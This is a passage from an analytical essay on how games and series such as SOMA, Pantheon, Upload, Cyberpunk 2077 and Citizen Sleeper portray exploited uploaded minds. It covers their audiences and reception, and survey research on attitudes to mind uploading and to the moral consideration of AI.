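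Playing the Sleeper shows how little freedom somebody can have even without a jailer. It probably produces more sympathy than interrogating Wan does, but less thought about digital minds. A player who questions Wan has to decide whether his fear matters, while a player who controls the Sleeper already shares its point of view and never faces that question. People protect their characters in all sorts of games, including Pac-Man, so wanting the Sleeper to live is weak evidence of what a player thinks of uploads. The testimony from Vice's interviewer and Ray fits this, since both vividly describe their own worry and exhaustion rather than the Sleeper's.

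One episode briefly puts the player, a fugitive, in the role of a bounty hunter. A mercenary called Ankhita asks for help in finding Ashton, a teammate who stole the AI that steers her ship. He took it to house the mind of another Sleeper, whose body was dying. Ankhita kills them both, regrets it, and offers to pay the player, who may refuse the money.

*Cyberpunk 2077* falls in between. The player suffers because of an upload, Johnny, and gradually comes to know him, so concern for Johnny competes with V's wish to survive. This tests whether someone regards an engram as a person better than anything in *Citizen Sleeper* does, but Johnny is a prisoner and a rival, never a worker.

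### The more direct picture of an uploaded worker

*Citizen Sleeper* presents the idea far more directly than *Cyberpunk 2077*. The Sleeper exists to work. Essen-Arp deceives it about the contract, gives the benefit of its labour to others, and hunts it when it leaves. On its page for the game, the publisher, Fellow Traveller, tells the player that to Essen-Arp "you are just property". In *Cyberpunk 2077*, Arasaka uses minds for their secrets and wants bodies to put them in, and a player could finish the game without thinking about work that an upload might do.

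But the Sleeper has already left the mine when *Citizen Sleeper* begins. The player's work is paid, casual and mostly for people who are nearly as poor as the Sleeper. Human workers on the station fare badly too. A man called Lem helps build a colony ship because the sponsor has promised its builders passage, then learns that the tickets are going to senior members of the union that runs the station. Lem can still give up on the ship and look for another job. Being an upload makes poverty more dangerous for the Sleeper, who is owned by a company and needs wages to buy the company's medicine, without which the Sleeper's body falls apart.

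## How the five works picture the wrong done to an uploaded mind

Essen-Arp controls the Sleeper with a drug. Other owners use resets, data caps or a fake office, and they don't all want the same thing from the minds they hold. The table compares the main cases in each work.

| | *SOMA* | *Pantheon* | *Upload* | *Cyberpunk 2077* | *Citizen Sleeper* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the scan or copy** | Catherine's laboratory, then whoever gets in | Logorhythms and Alliance, later governments | Horizen (later Betta); a living partner or relative controls the account | Arasaka | Essen-Arp |
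| **Consent** | Wan agreed to a copy aboard the ARK | David agreed while dying; Chanda refused | Nathan signed on a gurney; Tinsley had no choice | Paying clients agreed to storage; Alt and Johnny agreed to nothing | The human original signed; the Sleeper did not yet exist |
| **What the holder extracts** | A security cipher | Programming, later hacking and warfare | Fees, creations and private dreams, later clerical work | Clients' secrets | Mine work |
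| **Means of control** | Resets and deceit | Memory wipes and a false office | Throttling, freezing, threats of deletion, a ban on earning | Imprisonment and deceit | A rigged contract, a tracker, a body that decays without stabilizer |
| **Who does the harm** | Catherine and Simon, so also the player | Employers, then states | The company and the account holder | A corporation | A corporation and its bounty hunters |
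| **Remedy** | None, though the player can delete the scans | Extortion, escape and publicity | Money for living relatives, nothing for uploads | A break-in | Flight, and a friend who disables the tracker |

### Consent to something else

Chanda, Alt Cunningham and Johnny Silverhand never agreed to be uploaded. Most of the others agreed to a scan, but not to how it was later used. Wan wanted to live on the ARK, David Kim wanted to outlast his illness, and the Sleeper's original wanted to get out of debt. Whoever holds a scan can keep it after its original purpose is gone and use it for something else.

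Some of the consent was flawed from the start. Calixto opens his essay with an exchange from *SOMA*'s case files in which Robin Bass, before her scan, tells Catherine that she is nervous about the coin toss and wants to end up on the other side. Catherine replies that she wishes people wouldn't think of it like that. According to LP Archive, Bass killed herself after the scan. She had agreed to it because she expected it to transfer her, and Catherine, who operated the machine, knew this.

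The original can't always be trusted to speak for the copy, either. LP Archive also describes an earlier test in which crew member Imogen Reed started a machine that the WAU had altered. It began to simulate the room she was in, with a copy of Reed inside, and she quickly ordered her colleagues to shut it down. Her alarm is understandable, but the copy was presumably alarmed too and could not give orders. In *Citizen Sleeper* the conflict is about money. A rule that lets people decide what happens to their own copies would have protected neither Reed's copy nor the Sleeper.

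### Forgetting and remembering

What an owner wants largely determines how it controls the upload. Alliance wants Chanda to work willingly, and Catherine wants Wan to talk freely, so each needs a mind that doesn't know where it is, which resets and false surroundings provide. Horizen wants someone to go on paying, and its data cap works because Nathan remembers the last time he froze and Ingrid can see him freeze. The Sleeper, too, has to know that its body will fail without the drug.

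The two methods interfere with each other. If a mind forgets each threat, its owner can frighten it afresh each time, but can't rely on it having learned anything from the last one. A commenter on Young's post about *SOMA* suggested questioning Wan another way, by starting two copies of him in the same simulation and telling them that whichever gave up the cipher would go on existing. This horrible idea might well work on somebody calm, but it depends on both copies understanding that they are copies, and Wan can't bear to know that he is one.

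No upload in the five works obtains a remedy from a court. They escape, extort their way out, or get out because a living person steals the drive. This makes for better drama than a tribunal would, but the audience hardly ever sees what protecting an upload would involve. Molinsky, the podcaster who interviewed Silverstein and Liu about *Pantheon*, expects that he would want to upload at the end of his life, on several conditions, one being that uploaded people aren't "the intellectual property of the company that uploaded them". He evidently saw David's situation as something that might happen to him. His condition would help a careful customer, but not Chanda, who was uploaded without being asked.

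### Which works show labour abuse

*Pantheon* shows labour abuse in the strict sense. Chanda's loop is the clearest case, and David's captivity is another, even though he had consented to the scan. The Sleeper's time in the mine also qualifies, but it ends before *Citizen Sleeper* begins. The player experiences casual work under the threat of bodily collapse. In *Upload*, the only clear case is Betta's upload of Tinsley, while the paid uploads at Workload are borderline.

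Little in these grim stories clearly counts as torture. The 1984 UN Convention against Torture defines it as severe pain or suffering that an official, or someone acting with an official's consent, intentionally inflicts for a purpose such as getting information. Even without the requirement of an official, Wan's case fits badly. Catherine is after information, but she wants him calm, and his panic ruins each attempt. After the failure on the beach, though, she knows roughly what the next run will do to him and goes ahead anyway. "Cruel interrogation" is probably the fairest description. Betta's white room in *Upload* is closer to torture, because the questioning destroys Nathan. Carl Semken's copy can also suffer badly, but Simon only wants the electricity.

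Most of *Upload*, and Arasaka's luxury storage service in *Cyberpunk 2077*, show consumer exploitation. Arasaka's clients are both consumer and product, but in *Upload* the consumer and the victim are usually different people. Marinotti and Lubin observe in JURIST that Horizen leaves people only those two roles, consumer or product, and deletes anyone who is neither. Ingrid pays too much, which is an ordinary consumer complaint, but Nathan is what she pays for, and he stops thinking if she doesn't pay. Her bill is more like a ransom than a phone contract, although everyone in the series discusses it as a phone contract.

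### One shift, a thousand times

None of the five works contains a pure case of work without suffering, so this one is invented. An upload agrees to spend eight hours in a pleasant office checking easy insurance claims for $25 an hour. Her employer saves her state just after she agrees, runs the shift, resets her, and runs it again with a new batch of claims, 1,000 times in all. The batches differ because the same mind starting from the same state would presumably do the same work each time. She lives through 8,000 working hours, about four years of full-time work, and never remembers more than eight of them.

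If the employer pays only for the shift she agreed to, she gets $200 for work worth $200,000, or two and a half cents an hour. Paying her in full is difficult, because money credited at the end of the four-hundredth run is no use to the woman who did that run. A minute later, the reset wipes out everything that set her apart from the other runs. If the employer saves up the wages and pays the last run, she collects $200,000 and remembers earning $200 of it. She has been paid if all the runs are one person, but if they aren't, she has inherited most of the money from 999 other people. Every run could value some kinds of payment, such as a good lunch during the shift or money for a daughter they all remember. This question rarely comes up in the five works. The Sleeper's original is closest to the last run, but sleeps through the work and doesn't have to do even one shift. Alliance pays Chanda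 nothing, though he presumably believes that he will receive his salary.

Her consent was real, but it covered only one shift. Each run begins moments after she gave it, so at any point in the four years she would sincerely tell an inspector that she had agreed to the job and that this was her first day. Even if the employer had been honest and she had signed up for all 1,000 runs, she would still be unable to withdraw. If there is a one in a hundred chance that she refuses to continue on any given run, about ten runs will end in a refusal, and the employer can reset her each time and keep the other 990 shifts. If one refusal ended the contract, he could expect only about a hundred shifts before she stopped. He gets the extra shifts only by using the reset to ignore her refusals.

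He might answer that she always seems content. Molinsky's podcast includes a reading from "Staying Behind", in which a dying woman makes her family promise not to upload her, and her husband has it done anyway. A week after he follows her, an email arrives in which she says she is ecstatic most of the time. The narrator calls it "a recording of propaganda". The mother could be telling the truth, but nobody outside can tell. A thousand cheerful exit interviews with the claims checker would also be weak evidence, because the employer chose the state she starts from.

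Rest is the strangest of the three. If rest is only for recovery, she needs none, since she is never tired. But a human who works 8,000 hours over four years has about 27,000 hours left for other things, including sleep, while she has no time off. *Pantheon* shows this best, because the one private event in Chanda's day, his mother's phone call, is part of the job.

Chanda's loop is the closest match to the example, except that he never consented. If the figures in The Review Geek's recap are right, a computer running at his speed would get through the claims checker's 8,000 hours in about five and a half minutes. An inspector who visited that afternoon would find a contented worker who remembered only one easy shift. The other works match only parts of the example. Wan's copies are reset but do no work. The Sleeper has an unfair contract but remembers every shift, and so can decide to run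 away.

### The allegory problem

The discussion so far takes the stories literally, but most people probably don't. Damian Martin modelled the Sleeper's need for the drug on real dealings between companies and workers. Michigan Public explains the body's decay as planned obsolescence, the practice of making goods that soon need replacing. Ray, writing in Overland, calls the game an overt critique of capitalism and its need to protect property over life. Telltale TV's reviewer wrote about Chanda that the technology might seem far-fetched but the idea of corporations commodifying people does not. Marinotti and Lubin acknowledge in JURIST that nobody expects uploading soon, but they justify their legal analysis by calling *Upload* an "exaggerated mirror" of rules that people already live under.

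On this reading, the upload is a storytelling device, and audiences may learn something true about contracts, overtime and rent without forming any opinion about software.

But the allegory works only if the audience first accepts the upload as a person. Viewers would not see their own jobs in Chanda's if he were only a spreadsheet that Alliance recalculated every morning. Marinotti and Lubin explicitly assume, "for the sake of argument", that uploads are as capable, conscious and creative as living people. Without that assumption, *Upload* would show a company deleting files rather than holding people in servitude.

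The reply is right about what happens during the story, but readers can easily accept something for the length of a story. Readers of George Orwell's *Animal Farm* grieve for Boxer, the carthorse whom the pigs sell for slaughter, as a betrayed worker, but the book probably hasn't changed anyone's mind about horses.

In most of these works, the characters argue about whether an upload has a mind, and the plot depends on who is right, whereas no animal in *Animal Farm* wonders whether Boxer has one. In the third episode of *Pantheon*, Ellen, who had wanted David's upload deleted as a mere simulation, meets him in virtual reality and tells him that she can't be his wife but that they can keep talking. Telltale TV's reviewer calls this a break-up, which makes sense only if Ellen now sees him as a person. She changes her mind for reasons unrelated to work.

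*SOMA* goes further because its makers were interested in the literal question. Grip told Game Developer that hurting someone is wrong because of the bad experience it causes, and that nobody can wrong a metal can. He asked why he should care about a robot's pain if he was sure that it couldn't experience anything. Young thought the game was good at finding the gaps between people's ideas of what a person is and "wedging them open", and the long argument under his post supports him. Even so, a player can get through the scene without having an opinion, and the door still opens. The Escapist's walkthrough, *Keep Continuity in SOMA to Finish the Theta Cipher Puzzle*, lists ten steps and tells the player to "trick a certain man's brain scan into giving up the code".

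A rough test for any scene is to replace the upload with an ordinary human being and see how much of the scene remains. The Sleeper becomes a miner in debt whose employer controls the supply of his medicine, and almost everything remains. Nathan becomes a man whose girlfriend pays for his care and keeps reminding him of it, and only the freezing and some of the jokes are lost. Nothing remains of Wan's interrogation, because nobody can restart a human prisoner. Chanda's loop carries over only in part, because plenty of people feel that they live the same working day over and over, but no employer can make them actually do so.

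This weakens the view that the stories taught the public about digital labour. The fullest picture of an uploaded worker translates almost perfectly into human terms, and the scene that is hardest to translate involves no work. The best remaining support for that view is Chanda's loop, which occupies part of a single episode.

Viewers who take the uploads literally also learn less about other digital minds than they might expect. An upload has a childhood, a widow and a familiar face, so a viewer can accept him as a person because of the human being he used to be. Marinotti and Lubin say in JURIST that *Upload* differs from other stories of technological servitude because in it "human consciousness is the AI". A mind that began as software has no human past. Lakeview's residents run on the same company's computers as the AI Guys, but they treat one another as people and send the AI Guys to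 fetch things.

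## Who saw these works and what they took from them

*Cyberpunk 2077* has by far the largest known audience of the five works, though uploaded workers hardly figure in it. TechPowerUp (2020) reported CD Projekt Red's own count of more than 13 million copies sold by 20 December 2020, ten days after release. People kept buying the game after a launch so bad that Sony removed it from the PlayStation Store and console players asked for refunds. Statista's *Lifetime unit sales generated by Cyberpunk 2077* gives 25 million copies by October 2023, and RPG Site's *Cyberpunk 2077 has sold 35 million copies worldwide* (2025) gives 30 million in November 2024 and 35 million a year later.

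*SOMA* sold slowly and steadily. It sold 92,000 copies in its first ten days, about a third of what Frictional needed to recover its costs (GameSpot, *PS4/PC Horror Game SOMA Sells 92k Copies*). Sales reached a little over 250,000 after six months (Frictional Games, *SOMA 6 Months Later*) and a little over 450,000 after a year (PC Gamer, *A year after release, Soma has sold nearly half a million copies*, 2016). After releasing *Amnesia: Rebirth* in 2020, Frictional said that *SOMA* had sold more than a million copies on PC alone. D'Angelo's *SOMA Sells Over 1 Million Units on PC* quotes the studio as saying that it had passed the million "some time ago" and that console sales would add "quite a lot more". More than half of those million sales therefore came after the first year, which Frictional credited to word of mouth.

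*Citizen Sleeper*'s publisher, Fellow Traveller, reports players rather than sales, and announced on 11 September 2024 that the game had reached a million. Game World Observer (2024) pointed out that many of them may have come through Game Pass, Microsoft's subscription service. Subscribers can try a game at no extra cost, so the million probably includes people who played only briefly. Later totals are harder to interpret because a sequel came out in January 2025. WN Hub's *The audience for the Citizen Sleeper series has surpassed 2 million people* (2025) notes that nobody has disclosed how the players divide between the two games. On the sequel's first anniversary, Fellow Traveller's *Happy anniversary, Citizen Sleeper 2* credited the sequel with 2.5 million players, while the press release in GamesUnit's *Citizen Sleeper 2* gave the same figure for the whole series and called it "sales"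 in the headline. The million from 2024 is the safest number for the original game.

### *Upload*

Amazon has praised *Upload* without giving viewing figures. Broadcasting & Cable's *Amazon Orders Season Two of ‘Upload’* reports that Amazon called the first season "a worldwide success" when it renewed the series. After the second season, an Amazon executive said the show was among the most watched comedy originals on Prime Video, according to TV Insider's *‘Upload’ Receives Season 3 Renewal from Amazon Studios*. BGR's *One of the most watched TV shows this week* (2020) put it first in a ranking across the big streaming services two weeks after the premiere.

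The one independent audience measurement comes from Nielsen, the American ratings company. Adweek's *Week of March 7 Nielsen Streaming Ratings* (2022) lists *Upload* eighth among streaming originals in the week of 7 March 2022, when the second season came out, with 441 million minutes watched on American televisions. At half an hour per episode, that is about 15 million episode viewings. If the typical viewer watched all seven new episodes, about two million people watched, which is under 1 per cent of American adults. If the typical viewer watched two, the audience was about seven million, or nearly 3 per cent. The season's full audience was larger, since this was only its first week and Nielsen left out phones and laptops.

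Workload first appeared on screen in late 2023 and Tinsley's forced upload in 2025, so these viewers had seen neither.

### *Pantheon*, which few people could watch

The first season of *Pantheon* ran on AMC+ from 1 September to 13 October 2022. AMC dropped the series in January 2023, although the second season was already finished. Cartoon Brew (2023) explains that AMC was in financial trouble and had set aside $300 million to $400 million for programme write-offs. A spokesperson confirmed to Animation Magazine that the series was leaving both AMC+ and HIDIVE, the company's anime service. The trailers and clips also disappeared from the AMC+ YouTube channel.

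It is unclear how many people watched during those four months. The number was probably modest, since AMC would be unlikely to discard a finished season of a hit. The second season came out in October 2023, only on Prime Video in Australia and New Zealand. Most other viewers had to wait for Netflix, which released the first season in November 2024 and the second in February 2025.

Netflix publishes a downloadable file of viewing data that, according to Cartoon Brew's *Netflix's Most Viewed Animation In Second Half Of 2024* (2025), covers more than 15,500 titles and 99 per cent of all viewing on the service. The file would include only *Pantheon*'s first weeks on Netflix. Netflix also counts "views" by dividing total hours watched by running time, so eight people who each watched a different episode of the first season would count as one view.

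Even large Netflix viewing figures can't support the claim that *Pantheon* changed opinion by 2023, because researchers measured the attitudes in question before the Netflix viewers found the series.

### When the audiences arrived

Much of any effect *SOMA* had on its players also came before the AIMS survey began, so the survey would not show it as a rise. The effect would have been tiny anyway, because *SOMA* would have reached about 0.4 per cent of American adults even if a different one had bought each of the million PC copies.

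*Citizen Sleeper* and the first season of *Pantheon* came out at a better time for this purpose, in 2022, but their audiences were small. *Cyberpunk 2077* is the only one of the games that gained a large audience between the start of the survey and late 2023, when it sold about 12 million copies. If a third of these went to Americans, which is a guess, that would be four million people, or 1.5 per cent of adults. An ordinary survey couldn't detect a shift that small, even if the game had changed the mind of every one of them, and any shift in opinion would probably have been about imprisoned minds, not workers.

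The works with the largest measured audiences cover forced digital labour the least. *Pantheon* covers it the most, but was almost impossible to watch legally for most of 2023 and 2024.

### What critics took from *Pantheon*

Critics liked *Pantheon*, though few reviewed it. Its Metacritic score is 77 out of 100, based on eight reviews. Some critics wrote about its labour theme. Pulliam-Moore framed his review in The Verge around it, Telltale TV's reviewer recognised a familiar economic system in Chanda's loop, and Sci-Fi Bulletin's reviewer wrote of "slaves". Others focused on different themes. In Slant Magazine, Ross McIndoe admired how the series grounds its ideas in a family drama. Matt Kamen recommended it in Wired as an examination of "virtual immortality", and Samantha Nelson's IGN review of the second season was about connection and loss.

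These reviews are not enough to conclude that critics were evenly split, because they are not a random sample and don't all cover the same episodes. By the end of the second season, uploading has changed from a corporate crime into something families argue about.

The Standard's *A Cautionary Tale* reverses the labour theme, with the human worker who loses a job as the victim and the software as the threat. It opens with companies that want to replace their employees with software trained on those employees' own work, and presents *Pantheon* as the fear of this made real. The reviewer describes the uploads as a kind of AI that might acquire emotions. This reading has some basis, since David Kim and Vinod Chanda were employees before their companies scanned them. But a reader who accepted it would be more worried about automation and not necessarily more worried about digital minds.

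*Sam Altman loves this TV show*, a hostile essay in The Blaze, complains that the series has no God and no nature, and that life in it amounts to "a sort of Disneyland game". Catholic World Report had similar reasons for taking *Upload* seriously. Religious critics seem to object mainly to the artificial heaven, regardless of who has to work in it.

### What players said about Brandon Wan

Players who wrote about Wan's interrogation were often unhappy about it, but they tended to blame somebody else, either Catherine for her confession or Frictional for giving them no choice.

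If Grip wanted players to feel that they themselves had done wrong, the scene mostly failed with these players. Frictional had more success with the friendly robot that made some players return the game.

Other players, like Grey Dragon, treated Wan as a puzzle and wanted help solving it. The walkthroughs are written for such players, and presumably far more people have used them than have argued about personal identity under a critic's post.

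None of this shows how often players speak of guilt or torture. To find out, a researcher would have to collect every post about the scene from a few places over a fixed period and have two people sort them separately. The sorting would need care, since "I felt terrible for him" expresses pity, "I felt terrible" may express guilt, and "poor guy lol" could mean either or neither.

### What viewers said about *Upload*

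Ordinary viewers of *Upload* mostly discuss whether they enjoyed it, judging by the five audience reviews that can be quoted out of 364 on Rotten Tomatoes. Viewers posted them between 27 August and 20 October 2025, just after the last season, which included clerical jobs and a forced upload. One found the series a pretty entertaining way to pass half an hour, another praised its heart and humour, and the other three said they loved it. None mentioned work, ownership or rights.

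Five reviewers are too few to settle much. Even if 40 per cent of all reviewers had raised the subject, a random sample of five would include none of them about one time in thirteen. But this sample makes it unlikely that most viewers finished the series thinking about forced labour.

The longer IMDb reviews are a little more informative. One viewer lists mystery, comedy, romance, feuding and drama as things to love about the series. Another, writing two days after the premiere, describes a "hyper-consumerized near future" in which people can avoid death for a price, and praises the series for exploring ethical boundaries and the blind spots in how we see ourselves. This viewer thought about the premise with some care and saw a story about buying things. That is a fair interpretation of the first season, and arguably a better one than seeing it as a story about servitude.

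After playing *Citizen Sleeper*, Parrish wrote about the rights of copies, Ray about human workers, and Vice's interviewer mostly about his own nervousness.

### Who posts, and who doesn't

People who write about a series or a game are not typical of its audience. Even by the lower estimate of two million American viewers in a single week, fewer than one in 5,000 viewers of *Upload* left an audience review on Rotten Tomatoes.

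The bias also depends on where people were writing. Star ratings attract people who loved or hated something, and they leave little room for ideas. Essays attract people who already had an idea, so they are a poor guide to how often players have one. Young's readers were replying to a post that had asked whether it was wrong to question Wan, so naturally they discussed right and wrong. Help forums attract people who are stuck. Someone who read only the essays and comment threads would think *SOMA* had set its whole audience thinking about copied minds, while someone who read only the help forums would think hardly anyone had noticed Wan was a person.

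Silence is ambiguous too, because a viewer who was horrified by Chanda's loop but told only her husband leaves no public record, and neither does one who was looking at her phone during the scene. An interviewer could tell them apart by asking a random sample of viewers what they remembered, before mentioning uploads or work.

### Philosophers, lawyers and the AI industry

Some specialists have used these works, including Salisbury in philosophy, Marinotti and Lubin in law, and Bhargava in a book chapter. Their writing may shape how others think about uploads, but only Marinotti and Lubin's is mainly about servitude.

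People can use a work without learning from it. A lawyer who has held the same view of contracts of adhesion for years may explain them with a popular comedy because students will have heard of it. Evidence of influence would be a specialist saying that a game or series changed her mind, or a new argument appearing in the fiction before it appears in the journals.

The dates suggest that the main ideas passed from scholars to fiction, or at least developed separately. Bostrom described mind crime in 2014, the year before *SOMA*. The economist Robin Hanson argued in "If Uploads Come First" (1994) that cheap copying would drive an upload's wages down towards the cost of running it, and he expanded the subject into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. Liu's first story about Logorhythms did not appear until 2014. So economists and philosophers who write about the labour of uploads don't need *Pantheon*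 for the idea, though they may find it a convenient example.

The AI industry is a more interesting case because people there might one day decide how to treat digital minds. A small audience in the industry could therefore matter more than a much larger one elsewhere. In June 2025 the journalist Zoë Bernard reported in Vanity Fair that *Pantheon* was "well on its way to cult status" in Silicon Valley, particularly among people working in AI. The title of The Blaze's article names Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as a fan.

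Their admiration may have little to do with the show's moral concerns. The series includes wiped memories and a kidnapped engineer, but also immortality, billions of people living in the cloud and a heroine who becomes something like a god. Bernard praised its realism about the singularity, the point at which technology changes faster than people can follow. An engineer might love the series for that without thinking about Chanda's unpaid wages. Praise alone doesn't show moral influence, but citing the series in an argument for a rule about consent or deletion would count as evidence of it. Bernard's report also came nearly three years after the series began, when Netflix had already made it easy to watch.

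## Studies of science fiction and attitudes to uploading

Surveys, unlike reviews and forum posts, also reach people who never watch science fiction. *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets* (Brewer and Cuddy, 2025) reports a survey that asked Americans directly about mind uploading. The survey firm Qualtrics surveyed 1,015 adults online between 2 and 18 February 2024, with quotas for gender, age, race, education, income and region.

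Respondents said how often they watched science fiction films or television, on a scale from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). They also rated their support for "developing technology for uploading human minds to a computer system" from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). The average was 1.72, slightly on the side of opposition. Making other planets habitable had more support, averaging 2.28.

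People who watched more science fiction supported uploading more. After Brewer and Cuddy controlled for age, gender, income, politics, religion, news habits and overall viewing, support was 0.31 higher for each step up the viewing scale. That figure appears to be in points on the support scale. If so, someone who watches nearly every day would score about 0.9 points higher than someone who hardly ever watches, enough to take an average person from mild opposition to just past neutral.

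Brewer and Cuddy call the 0.31 a "total effect", a statistical term that doesn't imply that viewing caused the support. It combines a direct link between viewing and support with an indirect link through narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. Psychologists think that absorption makes people argue less with a story's message, so Brewer and Cuddy asked regular viewers how "mentally immersed" and "emotionally immersed" they felt. The direct link was 0.27 and the indirect link was 0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.12, so they found no sign that absorption explained support for uploading. More absorbed viewers did believe slightly more strongly that people will develop the technology.

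This was a crude measure of absorption. Anyone who watched less than a few times a month scored 0 for immersion, so the score partly measures how often people watched. The questions also covered science fiction in general, so viewers could not report that they were absorbed by Vinod Chanda's working day but bored by space battles.

### Why frightening stories might raise support

People who watch more science fiction like the idea of uploading more, even though much of the genre's treatment of it is grim. Brewer and Cuddy had expected this. Of the three *Black Mirror* episodes they discuss, "San Junipero" reunites two dead lovers in a simulation, but "White Christmas" has an enslaved copy and "Black Museum" has an upload that people repeatedly electrocute. They argue that even a menacing story gives viewers a vivid picture of what a technology could do. Their precedent is *The Lawnmower Man*,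 a 1992 horror film that created enthusiasm for virtual reality. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, similarly argue that science fiction gives meaning to new technologies. An episode about forced labour could therefore leave a viewer keener on uploading.

The survey can't show whether any of this happened, because Brewer and Cuddy questioned each person only once. They acknowledge that attitudes may have influenced viewing, though they doubt that many people feel strongly enough about uploading to choose their television by it. They are probably right, but a general liking for technology could produce the same pattern by leading people both to watch science fiction and to welcome uploading. Another of their results fits this explanation. Each step up in following science and technology news was associated with 0.42 of a point more support, a stronger link than the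 one with viewing, even though news reports seldom feature enslaved copies. Brewer and Cuddy controlled for news habits when they estimated the link with viewing, but two questions about the news can't capture everything that makes a person like technology.

### The scientist who uploads himself

Psychologists at the University of Helsinki had already used a short story to study approval of uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants. In the story, a scientist puts tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's functions to a computer. His body goes limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated statements about him, such as "The scientist acted in a morally correct fashion", on a seven-point scale.

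They also completed the group's twelve-item Science Fiction Hobbyism Scale, with items such as "I consider myself a major consumer of science fiction". The last column of the table shows how much the rating changed with each extra point on that scale, after the researchers allowed for other traits.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied in the story | Change per point of science fiction hobbyism (95% interval) |
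|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 Americans, online | Nothing | 0.10 less disapproval (0.03 to 0.18) |
| Study 1 | 160 visitors to a library in Espoo, Finland | Whether the mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain | 0.24 more approval (0.11 to 0.38) |
| Study 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | Whether his heart stopped as well as his brain, and whether the story described his feelings afterwards | 0.29 more approval (0.16 to 0.42) |
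| Study 3 | 303 Finnish students, online | Nothing | 0.21 more approval (0.10 to 0.33) |

The link between science fiction and approval of uploading is modest but consistent. In the Finnish studies, the approval ratings of two people at opposite ends of the hobbyism scale would differ by 1.3 to 1.7 points. Men approved more than women in the two library studies, but that difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for science fiction. People who cared about moral purity, or who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, approved less. In Study 2, people who feared death more also approved more, though this link weakened when the researchers controlled for disgust.

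The changes to the story made no detectable difference. One of them comes close to the subject of mistreated uploads. In Study 2, half the participants read how the scientist felt after the transfer and half did not, but this did not detectably change how they judged him. With about 110 people in each group, however, the study could reliably detect only differences of nearly 0.4 standard deviations or more.

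The hobbyism scale has the same weakness as Brewer and Cuddy's question, since it measures a taste for the genre but not which stories a person knows. One item is "I think science fiction is an interesting topic". *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, a later paper on the same subject, nonetheless summarises the result as showing that "exposure to science fiction increases acceptance" of uploading. The Helsinki group did not test the effect of exposure, since the only science fiction it gave participants was the scientist's story, which all of them read.

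More importantly, participants judged a scientist who invented the procedure, undergoes it himself and wakes up as the upload. Nobody owns him, and the story ends before anybody could reset him or put him to work. Approving of his decision means approving of a man taking a risk with his own life, which leaves open what Alliance may do to Chanda.

### Approving of uploading and caring about uploads

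Approval of uploading and concern for uploaded people can rise together, because both can rest on the belief that an upload is conscious. Somebody who thinks the scientist is awake inside the computer has a reason to welcome the technology, which saved him, and a reason to care how people treat him there. Neither reason applies to somebody who thinks the computer only imitates a dead man. Ellen Kim takes this second view early in *Pantheon*, while Molinsky, who would upload only if no company owned the result, seems to take the first.

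If science fiction mainly persuades people that an upload would be a person, then approval of uploading in these studies is an indirect sign of concern for uploads. But people also approve for reasons unrelated to concern. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) gave the scientist's story to 1,007 English-speaking adults and measured their personalities. They had predicted that psychopathic people would approve more, but that link was weak. When they tried Machiavellianism instead, meaning calculating self-interest and a readiness to manipulate others, it predicted approval more reliably, though the simple correlation was only 0.18. They suggest that Machiavellian people may see the technology as a way of controlling others. Ajit Prasad, who had Chanda kidnapped and scanned, would presumably approve of uploading for the same reason.

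That study left out science fiction because including it would have required a much larger sample, so it can't show whether fans approve for better reasons than manipulators do. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (2023) uses the same 1,007 people and also considers religion. On the seven-point scale, approval of the scientist averaged 4.58 among people who believed in no afterlife, 4.21 among those who were uncertain and 3.91 among believers. People who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things also approved less. Uploading may appeal to some people mainly as a substitute for heaven, and they may not have thought about the uploads who would be put to work.

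Concern can also lower approval of uploading. A viewer who took Chanda's loop seriously might conclude that no company should ever hold a scan, and so oppose developing the technology. Brewer and Cuddy would record her as an opponent of uploading, along with people who think the idea is silly. If *Pantheon* affected many viewers this way, support for uploading among its audience would fall.

These studies measured support for uploading, or something close to it, but not whether participants thought an owner may make an upload work without pay. They therefore can't show whether people who enjoy the fiction see uploads as possible victims. Researchers could find out by asking the same people about both.

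### Science fiction fans and the moral standing of AIs

In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) of the Sentience Institute surveyed 300 Americans online about moral concern for "artificial beings" and analysed the answers of 283. The survey was not specifically about uploads, as their definition of the term covered robots, problem-solving programs and "virtual copies of human brains". Participants also rated four statements about being a science fiction fan, such as "I am glad to be a sci-fi fan", on a seven-point scale.

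Fans gave AIs more moral consideration. Fan identity had a standardised coefficient of 0.30 for how much of a mind people expected future AIs to have, and −0.36 for moral exclusion, the belief that fairness doesn't apply to AIs. A coefficient of 0 would mean no link. Each extra point of fan identity went with 0.38 of a point less exclusion on a seven-point scale. Pauketat and Anthis list fan identity among the study's four strongest and most consistent predictors, along with prejudice against minds made of silicon, a belief that technology has something like a spirit, and positive feelings towards AIs.

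For a third measure, participants placed twelve entities, including a refugee, a murderer, a chicken, an apple tree and a robot, nearer to or further from the centre of their moral concern. The link between this score and fan identity was 0.07, which was not statistically significant. So fans don't seem to be kinder in general, and their concern seems more specific to machines. This could be because robot stories make people care about robots, or because people who already like robots seek out stories about them.

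Another result in the survey makes the second explanation a little more likely. Pauketat and Anthis also asked how often people dealt with robots or AI and how often they read or watched something about them, and averaged the two answers. This measure of contact had a weaker link with moral exclusion (−0.19) than fan identity did, and fan identity still predicted less exclusion after they controlled for contact. If exposure to stories explained most of the link, the amount of exposure ought to matter more than calling oneself a fan. But the measure is crude, since it mixes owning a robot vacuum cleaner with watching films, and a devoted fan may get more out of each film than other people do.

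The coefficients for fan identity also come from an early stage of the analysis, before Pauketat and Anthis controlled for people's feelings about AIs and their prejudice against silicon. If people who already felt warmly towards machines were drawn to the fiction, these coefficients overstate its effect. But if the fiction works by making people feel warmly towards machines, controlling for that warmth would hide part of its effect.

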